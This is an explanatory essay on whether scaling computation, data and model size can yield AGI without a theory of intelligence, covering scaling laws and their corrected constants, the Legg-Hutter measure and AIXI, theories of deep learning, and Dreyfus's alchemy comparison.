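# Can scaling produce AGI without a theory of intelligence? The argument and the comparison with nuclear science

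## What the scaling-only claim says

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do, and learn to do, the full range of intellectual work that people can. Several companies are trying to build one, and they rely heavily on scaling, which means using more computation, more data and larger models while leaving the basic method much the same. This has worked well for years, although nobody can say what intelligence is or fully explain why the training succeeds. Some researchers therefore make the scaling-only claim, that further scaling will produce AGI without any theory of intelligence. Such a theory would explain what intelligence is and how it works, and we could use it to predict which systems will have it.

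Critics answer that a field should understand the fundamentals of a breakthrough before it expects one. Some of them compare hoping for AGI from more scaling to hoping for fusion from more fission. Fission releases energy by splitting a heavy atomic nucleus, while fusion releases it by joining light nuclei. A bigger fission reactor produces more fission, and the critics suspect that a bigger language model likewise produces more of what language models already do. Whether they are right depends partly on what the proponents of scaling believe, which varies among them.

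### Definitions of AGI

People define AGI differently, and the choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines it as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", one of several definitions listed in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND prefer to define it as a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. They cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work.

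*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to make AGI measurable. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and weights them equally. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. These scores are now old, but their unevenness shows why a definition of AGI should include the ability to learn new things as well as perform tasks.

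*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* rejects humans as the standard for general intelligence, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. It favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. The objection to the word "general" seems fair, but it matters less to the dispute over scaling, where both sides usually use the word to mean a human range of abilities.

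Some people use the term "AGI" more loosely. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). The Australian specialists that Information Age consulted disagreed that the AGI era had arrived (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). A spiritual concept provides no test for whether a system is AGI, so Brockman's remark cannot settle whether scaling has produced AGI in the sense used here.

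### How developers build and scale the systems

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, defines the standard vocabulary in its glossary. A neural network is a program made of layers of many simple connected units, loosely inspired by brain cells. It learns by adjusting numbers, called parameters, that set the strengths of its connections. A large language model is an AI model, today a neural network, that learns from large amounts of text to perform language tasks.

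Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, and it takes the most computation. The model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a passage. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to improve later predictions. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

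Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces whole answers, and training rewards the good ones and penalises the bad ones. People can judge the answers, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often check them, which lets developers run this stage on very large numbers of problems.

Inference-time computation is the computation that a trained model uses while it answers. Developers can increase it by letting the model write out intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. The model then does better on hard mathematics and science questions, with no change to its parameters.

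Scaling used to mean bigger pretraining runs. It now also includes reinforcement learning and inference-time computation, so the phrase "the basic method left much the same" fits it less well. This broader meaning also makes the historical record hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six a year. GPT-5 outperforms its predecessor GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, even though OpenAI probably trained it with less computation. Crediting the past decade of progress to scale alone leaves out algorithmic improvements, which may have contributed about as much.

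### Three claims about scale

People who say that "scaling works" may be making any of three claims, which differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest version, the continued-gains claim, is that more scale will keep improving AI. It doesn't imply that scaling will produce AGI, and hardly anyone in the field disputes it for the near future. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that most leading researchers accept it, including many who are looking for something better. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said before he left the company, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the field has gone "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Both remarks are consistent with the continued-gains claim.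 The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus went further in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), arguing that extra data and computation had stopped bringing the large returns they once did. The Transformer article, published the following year, found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working any time soon.

A stronger claim, the scale-plus-ideas claim, is that scale will reach AGI when developers add ordinary engineering and some modest new ideas. Hassabis is its clearest representative. Transformer quotes him as saying that existing techniques might "just scale up" to AGI "with some innovation". He put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50 percent. Even so, in October 2026 he shortened his forecast for AGI from 3–5 years to 2–3 years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026), a Chinese news report on his interview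 with the Wall Street Journal.

The strict scaling-only claim is that scale is enough and nobody needs a theory of intelligence. Marcus attributes something like it to virtually the whole generative AI industry, and recalls that people could buy T-shirts with the motto "scale is all you need". His strongest evidence is a May 2022 post by Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, which said "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The post also lists remaining work, such as making the models safer and more compute-efficient. De Freitas thought these were problems of scaling, which is close to the strict claim, but a short post is weak evidence of his considered view.

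The fullest early statement of the idea is Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after OpenAI released GPT-3. According to the hypothesis, intelligence is "'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" at a scale that was then out of reach. Gwern called this a "radical theory" and thought that GPT-3 supported it. But he described GPT as "not the whole picture, but a big part" of AGI. He also regarded GPT-3's design as old and flawed, and expected better designs to help.

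Among people who now run leading AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic comes nearest to the scaling-only claim. In February 2026 he described a hypothesis he has held since 2017, the "Big Blob of Compute", to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. It holds that cleverness and new techniques do not matter very much and that a few other things do. He remembered listing seven:

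- the amount of raw computation
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal
- two matters of numerical stability, which keep a large training run from breaking down

Patel objected that a system with the true core of human learning would not need so much data or so many custom-built practice tasks. Amodei partly agreed, acknowledging that models train on trillions of tokens and no person encounters trillions of words. "There is a genuine puzzle here, but it may not matter," he said, guessing that it probably doesn't. He suggested that pretraining lies somewhere between human learning and human evolution, but said he did not know the full answer. He still put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 percent. Apart from wars and corporate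 turmoil, his remaining doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

Amodei makes that forecast confidently while admitting that he lacks the explanation, so his position fits the "no theory needed" half of the scaling-only claim well. It fits the "scale alone" half less neatly. Two of his seven items, the breadth of the data and the choice of objective, depend on judgement as well as quantity. Reinforcement learning on top of pretraining is a borderline case, because the network and the general way of adjusting it stay the same while what earns a reward changes. Amodei counts this as the same hypothesis applied in a new place, but a critic could count it as one of the new ideas that scale was supposed to make unnecessary.

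The pure scaling-only claim therefore has few defenders, and refuting it would not refute Hassabis's position. But the critics also argue against the expectation that AGI will arrive before a theory of intelligence, which someone who holds the scale-plus-ideas claim may share. AGI could require new methods without requiring a theory, since Hassabis's "one or two big ideas" could turn out to be techniques that somebody finds by trial and error and cannot explain.

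### The 2022 scaling law

Behind all this optimism stands a body of measurements. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or its computation. The best-known example comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their team at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the results:

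L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the loss, a measure of average prediction error. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over the text.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because no one can predict exactly how a sentence will continue. The term A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the extra loss due to finite training. Both shrink as N and D grow, at rates set by the exponents a and b. The constants E, A, B, a and b come from the fit, not from a theory of language or learning. Why the curves have this shape is a separate, unsettled question.

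A 2020 scaling law from Jared Kaplan and colleagues had led developers to put most of any extra computation into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher across a large range of tests. The fitted curve was therefore a good guide to training a model more than four times larger than most of those used to fit it. But the 2020 law had also looked clean, which shows that a clean-looking curve can mislead.

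Some of the published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original figures, and refitted the formula. The original constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter. The refit gives about 20, which matches both the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used to train Chinchilla and the results of their two other methods. The stated margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors traced the fault to the fitting program, which stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of summing them. Rounding in the published values added to the error.

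With the corrected constants, the predicted loss for a model of Chinchilla's size and data is

1.8172 + 482.01/(70 billion)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 trillion)^0.3658 = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.974

For ten times the parameters and ten times the data, the two shrinking terms drop to 0.0366 and 0.0324, and the total is about 1.886. Training computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so this improvement costs a hundred times as much computation. The original constants, before rounding, give different answers:

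| Constants | Lowest possible loss (E) | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Ten times both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 1.921 | 1.806 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 1.974 | 1.886 |

The two versions differ by 0.053 for the smaller model and by 0.080 for the larger one. The second gap is nearly as big as the whole improvement the corrected formula predicts. Later work has changed the constants again. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), a fit to 217 of the data points, all from smaller training runs, puts E at about 1.905, or 1.893 when the fitting uses the logarithm of the loss. If either figure were right, no model of any size could reach the 1.886 in the table. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) treats this as a general difficulty and names it after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event. These corrections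 don't overturn the finding that loss falls smoothly with scale, but they make it unwise to rely on the formula at very large scales, where a forecast of AGI would need it most.

Even if the constants were exact, the formula would predict only average error over a large body of text. It has no term for any particular ability. A loss of 1.974 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 13.9 percent on average (geometric mean). At a loss of 1.886 the probability is 15.2 percent, and with unlimited parameters and data it would be 16.2 percent. These figures don't show whether the larger model can prove a theorem, run a business or learn a new trade.

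Abilities do not have to follow the smooth curve either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. Gwern, who was enthusiastic about scaling in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, recognized the problem in 2020 when he asked, "How do we predict what emerges when?" Marcus draws a harsher conclusion from the same problem, that predicting words was never a measure of the comprehension that real intelligence requires. The formula alone cannot support that conclusion, because it has no term for abilities and so cannot show that one will fail to appear.

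To get from a scaling law to AGI, a proponent must therefore also assume that a system with low enough error will have the full range of human abilities. The 2022 law does not support that assumption, and it covers only pretraining. When Patel pointed out that no publicly known law of this kind existed for reinforcement learning, Amodei replied that scores on mathematics contests rise steadily with the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of other tasks. These trends are more relevant to that assumption because they concern abilities directly. But each trend is for a task that somebody has already chosen and found a way to score, and much of people's intellectual work has no such score.

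## What would count as a theory of intelligence

A theory could, in principle, show that low enough error brings the full range of human abilities. Critics of scaling reply that AI has no such theory, and nothing that does for it what nuclear physics does for a reactor. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "theory", because the word covers at least four things:

- a definition or measure, which fixes what intelligence is or how much of it a system has
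- an explanation of how brains or machines produce it
- a predictive law, which gives a number in advance, such as a model's error before anyone trains it
- a design rule, which tells engineers what to build

Nuclear physics provides all four for fission. Physicists can define a chain reaction, explain how neutrons split nuclei and so release more neutrons, calculate how much fuel the reaction needs, and use the result to design a reactor. A field can have some of the four without the others. The 2022 scaling law, for example, is a predictive law and even a design rule for dividing computation between model size and data, but it came without an explanation. Resolving the dispute over scaling would require a theory that we could use to calculate how much computation AGI takes, or to determine whether current methods can reach it at all.

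### The Legg-Hutter measure

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed the most thoroughly developed measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they surveyed some 70 informal definitions and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that returns an observation and a reward after each action. The reward is a number showing how well the agent is doing. In their Two Coins Game, for example, the agent guesses how many of two coins will land heads, sees them land, and wins a dollar if it guessed right.

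The measure adds up an agent's rewards over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^-K(μ) × V(π, μ)

Υ(π) is the intelligence of the agent π, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

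The full sum has infinitely many terms, but three environments are enough to see how it behaves. Suppose they are a game that rewards the agent for switching between two actions, the Two Coins Game with its prizes scaled to add up to 1, and chess. Suppose also that their shortest programs are 2, 3 and 10 bits long (real ones would be much longer), which makes their weights 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. A simple learner that always switches and always guesses one head earns 1 in the switching game, 1/2 in the coin game and nothing at chess:

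1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 1/2 + 1/1,024 × 0 = 0.3125

A chess computer that wins at chess and fails at everything else scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. An agent that acts at random scores 0.167, because it earns half the reward in the switching game and a third in the coin game.

Legg and Hutter would accept the chess computer's low score, since they rate IBM's Deep Blue very low themselves because it is too narrow to be generally intelligent. But the example also shows a weakness in their measure, because the simple learner's score would rise by only 0.001 if it went on to master chess. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the general objection that the score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. People's advantage over simple programs presumably lies in complicated environments, so the measure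 gives little weight to the abilities that a forecast of AGI is about.

A worse problem is that K depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs the programs. Imagine a machine with chess built in, on which chess takes 1 bit, the switching game 3 and the coin game 4. None of the agents behaves any differently, but the ranking changes completely:

| Agent | Switching game | Two Coins Game | Chess | Score, plain machine | Score, machine with chess built in |
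|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learner | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Random agent | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Chess computer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.500 |

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter himself showed that any computable agent can score as close to the maximum as you like, given a suitable reference machine. They therefore called the measure "entirely subjective". A uniquely natural reference machine would remove the difficulty, but nobody has found one.

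### Why nobody can compute AIXI

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about its world, and initially gives each the weight 2^-K. As observations come in, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted them. Before each action, it considers every possible future under every remaining hypothesis and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. This completely specifies an ideally intelligent agent, but no computer can run it.

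K cannot be computed. Suppose you try all programs in order of length to find the shortest one that produces a given output. Some of them never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which ones. A short program that has run for a year may run forever or may produce the right output tomorrow, so you can never rule it out. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives this as the reason the Legg-Hutter measure is also incomputable.

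Some incomputable quantities are limit computable, which means that a program can print a provisional answer and keep revising it until it settles near the right one, although nobody can tell when it has done so. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not limit computable. One reason is that two actions may have exactly equal expected rewards, and establishing that they do is too hard. Another is that the original definition counts only futures in which the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter repaired the definition and accepted actions within a small margin of the best, and the resulting agent is limit computable.

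That result leaves AIXI credible as an ideal but gives engineers little to work with. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes a practical approximation that considers a narrower range of hypotheses. Legg and Hutter returned to the subject with a team at Google DeepMind in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). They concede that, with brute-force approximations, computation must grow very rapidly to produce only linear gains in intelligence, and that this theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not directly provide a design for a combustion engine.

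The measure has another defect as a guide to the resources AGI would require. K depends on a program's length but not its running time, and the formula doesn't account for the agent's own computation. Two agents with the same rewards get the same score, however much more computation one of them needs.

### Learning efficiency and compression

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence should concern learning more than performance. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. If two systems reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 20 rounds and the other after 20 million, the first is more intelligent. Bennett (2025) explains in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that, by this standard, an AGI is a system that acquires skills at least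 as well as a person does. Bennett also points out that Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, uses Kolmogorov complexity. It therefore has the same problems with computability and the choice of machine.

Chollet's idea fits the definition of AGI as a system that can learn to do new work, and it makes Patel's objection to Amodei about the trillions of tokens that models train on more precise. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what we count as practice. If pretraining is practice, language models are extremely inefficient learners. If it is closer to human evolution, it counts as part of what the system knew at the start, and the same models look much better, because they can learn many new tasks from a few examples. If it falls somewhere between the two, as Amodei suggests, the score is undetermined. Even an agreed score would only describe an existing system, and wouldn't show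 whether ten times the computation would produce a more efficient learner.

Bennett's more basic complaint is that these measures treat intelligence as a property of software alone. Success also depends on the hardware and the surroundings, so he prefers to measure how well the whole system adapts with limited time and energy. He grants that enough scale will eventually work, but adds that "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence". His survey gives no estimate of how long that might take, and it is hard to see how his definition could be used to make one.

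Another family of accounts equates intelligence with compression. Anything that predicts text well can also be used to store it compactly. A token to which a model gave a probability of one half takes one bit to record, and a token at one eighth takes three. A language model's loss is therefore the average number of bits needed per token. The predicted loss for a model like Chinchilla is about 2.85 bits per token, and a hundred times the training computation would reduce it to 2.72. On this view, pretraining makes a model more intelligent because the only way to use fewer bits is to find patterns in the text, including patterns in the world that the text describes.

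The compression account rests on a theorem about Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor that forms the learning part of AIXI. When it predicts a sequence that some program generates, the number of mistakes it makes over the whole infinite sequence is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. Changing the reference machine alters that length only by a constant, so the theory of prediction avoids the worst of the subjectivity in the theory of action. The theorem is a predictive law about learning, derived from first principles. However, it limits the number of mistakes but not the amount of computation, and the predictor it describes is incomputable.

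Genewein and colleagues use this work to make a cautious case for current methods. They suggest that pretraining a huge model on internet text approximates universal compression, and that the approximation improves with scale. AIXI's design also requires planning on top of the predictor, and they leave open how far reinforcement learning and today's agent software provide it. They find no fundamental theoretical obstacle to taking current methods well beyond AGI, but describe their own arguments as neither complete nor conclusive. Because the argument concerns the limit of unlimited resources, it doesn't establish whether real systems can get close enough to that limit for it to matter.

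Compression may also be the wrong target. In Bennett's experiments with binary arithmetic, a learner that chose the hypothesis that ruled out the least while still fitting the examples generalised 110 to 500 percent better than one that chose the simplest hypothesis. Binary arithmetic is a very small test, and Bennett has his own theory to promote. Still, the result counts against a pure compression account, which has to treat the simplest hypothesis as the most general one.

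### A theory from brain science

None of these accounts describes how a brain produces intelligence. In *Creating Intelligence*, Overmann (2026) calls neuroscience "notoriously data-rich but theory-poor". His own proposal is a good example of a brain-based theory of intelligence.

Overmann starts by observing that brains represent things by groups of neurons that fire together, with at least 99 percent of the neurons silent at any moment. He treats each group as a set. If 20 neurons out of 2,000 are active, there are about 4 × 10^47 possible sets, so a small patch of brain can represent an enormous number of distinct items. The brain then needs a memory that can retrieve a whole set from a part of it, as a few notes can bring back a tune. For this, Overmann uses a network with a greatly enlarged middle layer. The connections into that layer are fixed. The network learns by switching on individual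 connections from that layer to the output, without the fine numerical adjustment that neural networks rely on. He proposes that both the neocortex and the cerebellum run versions of this algorithm, and that it is the basic operation of all thought.

Overmann's proposal gives both an explanation and a design rule, since he has published working code for the memory. He offers little evidence for the larger claim. He takes the algorithm's short length, about 50 lines, as a strong sign that it is biologically plausible, but many short programs have nothing to do with brains. He expects a minimal AGI built this way to cost less than any attempt based on scaling, but doesn't calculate the cost. Compact systems that can parse and produce basic language are still only a hope, while language models already do that and much more, so for now the approach based on a theory of the mind is well behind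 scaling.

Narrower hypotheses about the brain have better support, though they explain far less than a theory of intelligence would. One is that the visual system tries to reduce redundancy in what the eyes send it, which is a form of compression. This accounts for cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, and artificial networks trained on images develop edge detectors as well. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, say that some predictions of this sort hold "suspiciously well" in neural networks.

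### Theories of deep learning

Most current theoretical work is about the training method rather than intelligence. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, and a theory of it would explain why training works, what the network's parameters end up doing and how performance depends on the set-up. Such a theory could be complete without explaining what intelligence is.

Simon and 13 colleagues make the best recent case that this theory is on its way. They call it "learning mechanics" because it describes how a network moves through the space of possible parameters, much as physics describes how objects move through space. Part of their evidence comes from simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly. For instance, if you remove the nonlinear steps from a deep network, the equations show that it learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Similarly,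 real networks often learn simple functions before complex ones.

Other results concern the learning rate, the size of the adjustment the training program makes at each step. If the loss is shaped like a valley with curvature c, and the learning rate is η, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc, so the steps overshoot by more and more once c exceeds 2/η. In experiments where each step used all the data, the curvature rose until it reached about 2/η and then hovered there. Theorists can now explain why it stops rising and can closely predict the path of the parameters, but they can't fully explain why it rises.

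Developers already use some of the theory as a design rule. The best learning rate usually changes as they make a network wider, and searching for it again on a very large model takes a lot of compute. Mathematicians who studied networks of infinite width worked out how the settings should change with size, so developers can now tune a small model and carry the settings over to a large one.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to little so far. They write that training large models "remains more alchemy than science" and that theory plays little part in daily practice. They respond to the objection that able people have worked on this for decades without success by arguing that the most informative networks are recent, that many more researchers have joined, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They list ten open problems that they expect the field to solve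 in the next ten years. That hope seems reasonable, though partial successes cannot show that the results will combine into one theory.

Even a successful theory of deep learning may not settle the argument about AGI. Simon and colleagues study the physics of deep learning. They distinguish it from a biology, which examines the mechanisms inside a trained network, and a psychology, which covers the network's capabilities and goals. A forecast of AGI is a claim about capabilities, so it belongs to the psychology, which they place farthest from their own work. They also think the field needs a theory of data, because what a network learns depends on the structure of its training data.

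### Deriving a scaling law

Simon and colleagues list the shape of the scaling curve as one of their ten open problems. Loss falls as a power law, so each tenfold increase in data multiplies the reducible part of the loss by the same factor. They say nobody knows why loss follows this pattern. No existing framework reliably predicts the law's exponent across realistic conditions.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives the best partial answer. It starts from two facts about text. The first is that the relation between two tokens weakens with distance, shrinking roughly as n^-β for tokens n places apart. The second is that the next token becomes easier to predict the more of the preceding text you know. With n tokens of context, the uncertainty that more context could still remove shrinks as n^-γ.

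A model has to learn these relations from a finite sample. With D training tokens, the random noise in any measured correlation is about D^-1/2, so the model can detect a relation at distance n only if n^-β is larger than that. This gives a longest usable distance, n*, and the loss follows from it:

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

reducible loss ∝ (n*)^-γ = D^(-γ/(2β))

The power law follows from the calculation, and its exponent depends only on the text. In this account, more data improves a model mainly by letting it use words further back in the passage.

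Cagnetta and colleagues measured both quantities in two collections of text, then trained models from scratch to check the result. For TinyStories, a set of short stories written by AI, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, so the exponent should be 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or about 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Ten times the data should cut the reducible loss on the stories by about 35 percent. Halving the reducible loss should take about 42 times the data for the stories and nearly 140 times for Wikipedia. The measured learning curves agreed with these predictions within the margins of error over most of the range tested.

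The result is impressive because the formula has no constant that the researchers could adjust to fit the learning curves. It still depends partly on language models, though. Nobody can count how often every long passage occurs, so the team estimated γ from the losses of trained models and checked that several kinds of model gave consistent values. The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach, an assumption the team expects to fail for shallow networks. The tests reached back only a few tens of tokens, while commercial models train on trillions of tokens and handle contexts of 100,000 or more. Nobody has derived the 0.3658 in the corrected 2022 law this way.

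Cagnetta and colleagues also mention a rival explanation from 2023, in which knowledge comes in discrete pieces, a few useful very often and most only rarely. A model that learns the most useful pieces first would show a smooth power law overall, even if it learned each piece suddenly. They also cite work from 2026 that found power laws in artificial data with no explicit power-law structure, which suggests that the statistics of language cannot fully explain these laws.

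The derivation is of limited help in estimating the cost of AGI. It covers the case where data is the only limit, so it has no term for computation or model size. If it holds at larger scales, developers could use it to calculate how much text they need to reach a given loss, but they would still have to guess what a model with that loss can do.

### Which theory is missing

The sentence "there is no theory of intelligence" is false if taken literally, because Legg and Hutter's measure is defined as precisely as quantities in physics, and the theorem about ideal prediction is a law of learning. The claim that AI engineers work without any theory is also too strong, since they use scaling laws to plan training runs and mathematical rules to set learning rates.

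The complaint is fairer when it concerns explanation. People have proposed many explanations of how minds produce intelligence, but none is as widely accepted as the theory of the chain reaction is among physicists. The physicist David Deutsch thinks the missing piece is an explanation of creativity.

A narrower version is true, and it matters most for the scaling-only claim. No theory can predict the range of a trained system's abilities from its training method, data and amount of computation. Genewein and colleagues, who include the inventors of the best-known measure of intelligence, say the question of how computation translates into capabilities is hard to answer, and they extrapolate from benchmark scores instead. Without such a theory, nobody can calculate how much computation AGI needs in the way a physicist can calculate how much uranium a reactor needs, or show by calculation that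 current methods will fall short.

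## The argument that understanding must come first

Critics of scaling regard the lack of such a theory as a reason not to expect AGI. Their reasoning, the understanding-first argument, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Building AGI requires a basic insight into how intelligence works.
2. Nobody has that insight.
3. Nobody gets a missing insight by enlarging systems that people built without it.
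4. So we should not expect AGI from scaling.

The conclusion has a strong form, that scaling cannot produce AGI, and a weak form, that we have no good reason to expect it to. Even if the weak form is true, AGI could arrive next year, just as a lottery ticket can win when its holder had no good reason to expect it to. The weak form also doesn't imply that AGI is decades away, because not knowing when AGI will arrive isn't the same as knowing that it will take a long time.

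Bui (2025) defends the strong form in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, writing that AGI "cannot emerge from current neural network paradigms regardless of scale". Bui supports this partly with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and the people outside cannot tell that the person doesn't know the language. Searle concludes that following rules is not the same as understanding. But the thought experiment assumes that the answers are good, so if it succeeds, it shows that a machine could do intellectual work without understanding it. Such a machine could still be an AGI as most people in this dispute use the term.

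### Alchemy, arithmetic and skyscrapers

The comparison of AI with a misguided science is much older than language models. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper written for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) attacked programs that followed explicit rules. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but in 1960 the chess program he had written with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus found a similar pattern in problem solving and machine translation, where quick early success led to great optimism, and then progress stalled.

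Dreyfus thought researchers stayed confident because they pictured intelligence as a continuum, on which their programs had started near the bottom and would move up. Two of them, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, wrote that nobody had ever demonstrated an insurmountable obstacle along the way. Dreyfus rewrote their statement as a fifteenth-century alchemist might have put it, with the philosopher's stone as the goal. Alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and after several hundred years of failing to turn lead into gold they would not give up. Dreyfus says people did eventually get gold from lead, but only once they had reached "the chemical level or the even deeper level of the nucleus". The change has to happen in the nucleus, because no chemical reaction turns one element into another, as Dreyfus notes two pages earlier.

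Dreyfus admits that he cannot rule out success in advance, and asks his readers to look at "the promises and the results". This is an argument for the weak conclusion, but he also argues for something closer to the strong one, though only for digital computers. His example is a chess program, which needs a definition of "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on things like who has the initiative and whether a forced checkmate is possible, but fully defining those requires mentioning which pieces are in danger, so the definition is circular. A human player avoids this problem by leaving the word vague until a decision requires more precision. Dreyfus held that a digital computer by definition could not do this, and that machines that could would have to be "of an entirely different sort".

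Dreyfus turned out to be partly right. Hand-written rules never mastered ordinary language, and the systems that eventually did are neural networks, whose individual parts have no function that is simple to describe. Dreyfus quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon suggesting that such problems might need a machine of this kind. But neural networks run on ordinary digital computers. Dreyfus had also expected the rapid growth in possible moves to defeat fast search in chess, but Deep Blue, which relied heavily on such search, beat the world champion in 1997. He had urged researchers to work out first how human thought deals with ambiguity, but those who replaced rules with networks found a new method without doing so.

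Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Addition* (2007) makes the argument as a parable. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, imagines people who can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their calculators use a table, typed in by experts, of sums for numbers from 0 to 100. If you enter 200 plus 200, the calculator displays an error. The best experts think it will take at least a hundred years to build a calculator that adds as well as a twelve-year-old.

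People in this world suggest remedies such as storing more sums, or building a machine that learns about numbers as children do, or one that reads about them on the web. None of these people tries to find out what addition is. A table of sums for 0 to 100 has 10,201 entries, and a table for every number below a million has a trillion, but even the larger table has no entries for a million or anything above it. The method of carrying digits fits in a paragraph and works for numbers of any length. The premise that making a system larger cannot supply a missing insight is most convincing here, because a bigger table brings nobody closer to the rule.

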